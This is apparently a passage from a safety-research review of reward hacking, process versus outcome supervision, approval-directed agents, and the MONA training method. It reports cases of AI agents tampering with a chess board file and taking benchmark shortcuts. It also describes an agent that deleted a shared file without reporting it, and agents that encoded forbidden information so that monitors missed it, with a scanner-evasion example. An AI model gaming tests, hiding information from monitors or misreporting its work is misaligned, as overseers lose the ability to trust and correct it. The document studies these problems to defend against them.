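The evidence for updating the reference is mixed. Burns and colleagues tried a chain in which each model supervised a slightly larger one. This clearly helped on chess puzzles, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences. Each new reference learns from the previous one, so nothing outside the chain corrects an error that every model passes on. AlphaGo Zero also updated its reference repeatedly, but it had the game result as an outside check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that when agents and their evaluators adapt to each other, performance measured by independent criteria can stagnate or fall.

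Audits by a judge that had no part in the training can reveal such a decline. Burns and colleagues measured how much this information could help by using correct labels to stop training at the best moment. This recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in predicting preferences, and 15 more on language tasks, than training to the end. They did not consider it a practical method, because a weak supervisor lacks correct labels.

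Without a trusted judge, a developer can still look for a warning sign in the student's distance from its teacher, which can be measured without knowing the truth. In the teacher-hacking experiments, when students trained on new answers, this distance fell in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. When they trained on the fixed dataset, the distance departed from that line around the time the hacking began. However, this sign would not reveal an error that the student learns by matching its teacher more closely.

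An audit also has to include the failures it finds in its scores, such as answers that a program can't read. Li and colleagues examined 13 groups of saved models, each with both healthy and failing versions. When they measured ranking quality only on readable answers, the top-scoring model was a failing version 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice. When they counted unreadable answers as zero, the top-scoring model was never a failing version.

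## Cheating and oversight under the two kinds of grading

An outcome reward credits a result even if the agent got it by tampering with the test. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish at chess, which they could not do by playing fairly. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs.

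Grading by moves does not automatically prevent this. A program that only compared Stockfish's scores before and after the edit would record a centipawn loss of zero, because the agent's position improved and centipawn loss counts every improvement as zero. The grader has to judge the act of editing the file.

### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured this in seven agents that built models to predict data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. In one task, many records came from the same source, such as a single user, so an agent could look up that source's earlier results instead of learning to predict new ones.

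Two judge models classified 57.1% of the runs as cheating, on average. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the prompt lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

Some newer models rarely cheat on a different set of tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one case of cheating. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using,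 and finished without reporting it.

These rates do not show what in training caused the behavior, because neither benchmark compares versions of the same model trained with outcome rewards and with decision grades. The rates also depend on what the agents have just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

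### The argument for grading decisions

The research organization Ought (2022) set out the case against outcomes in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Stuhlmüller and Byun. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Many important tasks produce no results in time to train on. Examples are forecasts decades ahead and decisions about public policy.
2. Where developers can measure results, the measure does not fully distinguish work that is good from work that seems good.
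3. Training favors whatever raises the measure most easily. For a capable agent, that may eventually mean compromising the sensors or corrupting the institutions that do the measuring.
4. People can divide a long task into short steps that each make sense on their own.
5. A judge can tell whether a step is good, and why the agent took it, without waiting for the result.

Ought gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trusting a system without outcomes to judge it by. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, although nobody had launched one before.

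The chess and BaitBench results support the second and third premises, as does Uesato and colleagues' finding that outcome training left many reasoning errors in solutions with right answers. Evidence for the fourth premise is mixed, since dividing a task can leave out what the task was meant to find, as happened in detecting deception. Ought also concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones.

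Ought's definition of process supervision is narrower than grading each decision. It classes MuZero as outcome-based, even though a search grades MuZero's moves, because the final results shape every part of the program. The argument therefore applies fully only to decision grades that do not come from results.

### Agents that act on approval

In 2014, Christiano proposed a design of this kind called an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly an overseer, the person or model acting as its reference, would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

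Christiano's main argument is that mistakes do less harm in this design. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, which people can notice and correct. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction. The drawback of the design is that the agent takes only actions that look good to the overseer, so the overseer has to become more capable along with the agent, as in iterated amplification.

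The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. Suppose the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives a safe crossing +1, a detour 0 and a collapse −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of −9.01 and the agent takes the detour.

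### Whether a stronger judge knows enough

To grade an action properly, as the fifth premise requires, the overseer must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good the action is. Christiano calls the difficulty of doing this the informed oversight problem. For example, an agent that has copied a story knows which book it came from, but even an overseer who is a much better writer might have to search every book to find out.

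One solution discussed in *informed oversight* is to show the overseer the agent's thoughts as well as its action. The overseer then has all the agent's information, but must also understand how the agent thinks. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers another of Christiano's ideas, rewarding the agent for explaining its action informatively. This reward may be too small if a good explanation would lower the action's rating. Suppose the copied story earns 8 points if the overseer believes it is original and 2 if the overseer knows it was copied, while an honest explanation earns a bonus of 3. The agent then gets 8 points for hiding the source and 5 for admitting it. The bonus would have to exceed the most the agent could gain by hiding something, and the developer does not know that amount.

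BaitBench gives some evidence that judges can recognize cheating. Its two judges agreed on 93.6% of their verdicts, and the agents usually left signs that they had noticed the problem. But the judges also saw each solution's score on the hidden test, which is an outcome, so their agreement does not show that they could have caught cheating from the agents' steps alone. The judges agreed least on a task with no pattern to learn, where one found cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

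Greater ability does not close the gap either, since KataGo's evaluations were badly wrong in its games against an adversary that otherwise plays poorly. The fifth premise is reasonable for steps whose purpose is clear to the overseer, but it is unproven for other steps.

### MONA: approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a training method meant to work even when the overseer cannot detect cheating. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two actions earn a reward together that neither could earn alone. Training repeats these steps:

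1. The agent takes an action, such as writing tests for a program.
2. The overseer scores it by adding any immediate reward to a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes the forecast without observing what the action leads to.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to this score alone.
4. The agent takes its next action, which gets a separate score.

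Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the first action with the rewards that follow it. Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and earns its second reward when the program passes its own tests. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they cover all the cases. With made-up scores, the two methods treat the first action as follows:

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
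|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct but too simple | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write simple tests. MONA gives it no reason to prefer them, although it does not penalize them either.

This is the same as setting the discount factor to zero, so later results cannot correct a wrong forecast. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because agents also learn from later results how to cheat over several steps. They prove that an agent trained on an expert's values does at least as well as the expert, which also holds for other grades based on a reference's values.

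### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same scores for each step. They differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions. Ordinary training produced cheating in all three experiments and MONA did not, so scoring each step was not enough to prevent cheating.

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash on the programming task, with instructions to start out as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good tests. The pattern appeared across ten training runs of each method.

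In the second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score barely changed and was about as high as an agent could get without using nationality.

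The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent is meant to push in one box, but an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then scores with both. With perfect forecasts, the MONA agent pushed in only one box. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the forecasts, the agent had to count rewards from more steps ahead to finish the task, but at some planning lengths it still did well without cheating.

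### The cost in performance

MONA can be expected to earn less reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximize the total reward over the whole task. Whether this is a real loss depends on what the reward fails to measure. In the programming task, the MONA agent scored lower but wrote better programs. In the loan task, the MONA agent was less accurate, but it could have gained the extra accuracy only by using forbidden information.

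The forecasts are a more practical problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the grid task and confirmed from the published data that agents cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. It then replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones. The best version with calibrated forecasts also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect forecasts. Although these were small pilot runs, and the paper attributes the low figure to insufficient training, they show that an agent can avoid cheating by accomplishing very little.

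Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because monitoring could still detect most cheating. They intended it for later agents whose strategies people cannot follow, and for uses where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

### Gaming the overseer

An agent trained with MONA still benefits from influencing the score of its current action. For instance, it can flatter a user in a single answer. In the programming task, it can cheat at the second step by writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. The experiments in *VeriGate* showed that learned graders are vulnerable to this. Teacher hacking is a similar risk when the overseer is a teacher model.

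Farquhar and colleagues reply that cheating within one step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many. They advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and combining MONA with other methods that help overseers. This is a practical argument rather than a guarantee, because a single command can delete a database and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.

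MONA also removes only the incentive to cheat that its own training would create. An agent may have learned to cheat before that training, or may take the first step of a cheat because that step happens to look good by itself.

### Rejecting good plans

An overseer who approves only what makes sense to them will reject some excellent ideas. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that defends its design for a particle accelerator with an argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would have had great difficulty learning AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised experts.

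They reply that the overseer needs to recognize a useful action, not invent it, and can ask a research team or a more capable predictor for help. In Go, refusing move 37 would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the measure of success is flawed, a strange plan with a high score may be a discovery or a cheat, and a developer cannot tell which from the score. The objection is therefore strongest when the outcome can be trusted, which is when a developer has little need for MONA.

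### When forecasts come from outcomes

A natural way to improve an overseer's forecasts is to check them against results, but this can bring the cheating back. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to it. They describe a range of ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

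| How the overseer scores an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it is if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
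| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any cheat that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Has the agent finish the real task | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

The programming and loan experiments used the second approach. Many decision grades belong near the bottom of the table. Farquhar and colleagues specifically exclude rollout labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which depend on results. On-policy distillation grades the student's token without using what happens after it, but the teacher may have been trained with rewards for results. If the teacher learned to cheat from those rewards, its grades could teach the student to cheat too.

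This conflicts with accuracy. Real results are the best protection against a reference that misjudges positions, as in AlphaGo Zero, but only if the agent cannot tamper with them. The more closely a developer fits an overseer to results that an agent can manipulate, the more the overseer will approve of manipulation.

### Grading actions and grading written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. A grader can score the reasoning text or the action, such as a command the agent runs. If the grader penalizes the text, the agent can avoid the penalty by changing what it writes while still acting the same way.

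Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is what the monitor cannot detect. In their example, an agent earns money by sending malicious software. If a scanner's warnings lower the agent's reward, ordinary training may teach it to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not reward compressing the software unless the compression made the action look more useful to the overseer.

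A penalty on reasoning text can also remove useful evidence. In BaitBench, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as cheating. If a developer penalized agents for mentioning the shortcut, they might cheat just as often and mention it less.

But leaving the text unpenalized does not ensure that it is honest. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid nationality in the tone of its summary. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The reward for accurate decisions was enough to make it encode nationality, because its later decision depended on the summary.

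Decision grades can shape reasoning text even when nobody intends to penalize it. For example, on-policy distillation usually grades the student's reasoning as well as its actions. If the teacher seldom writes down its shortcuts, the student may learn to leave them out too, whether or not it stops taking them. A developer can avoid this by calculating rewards only from actions and having a monitor read the reasoning to flag runs for investigation. Removing all the flagged runs from the training data would restore some of the pressure to hide cheating, because the only cheating left in the data would be what the monitor had missed.
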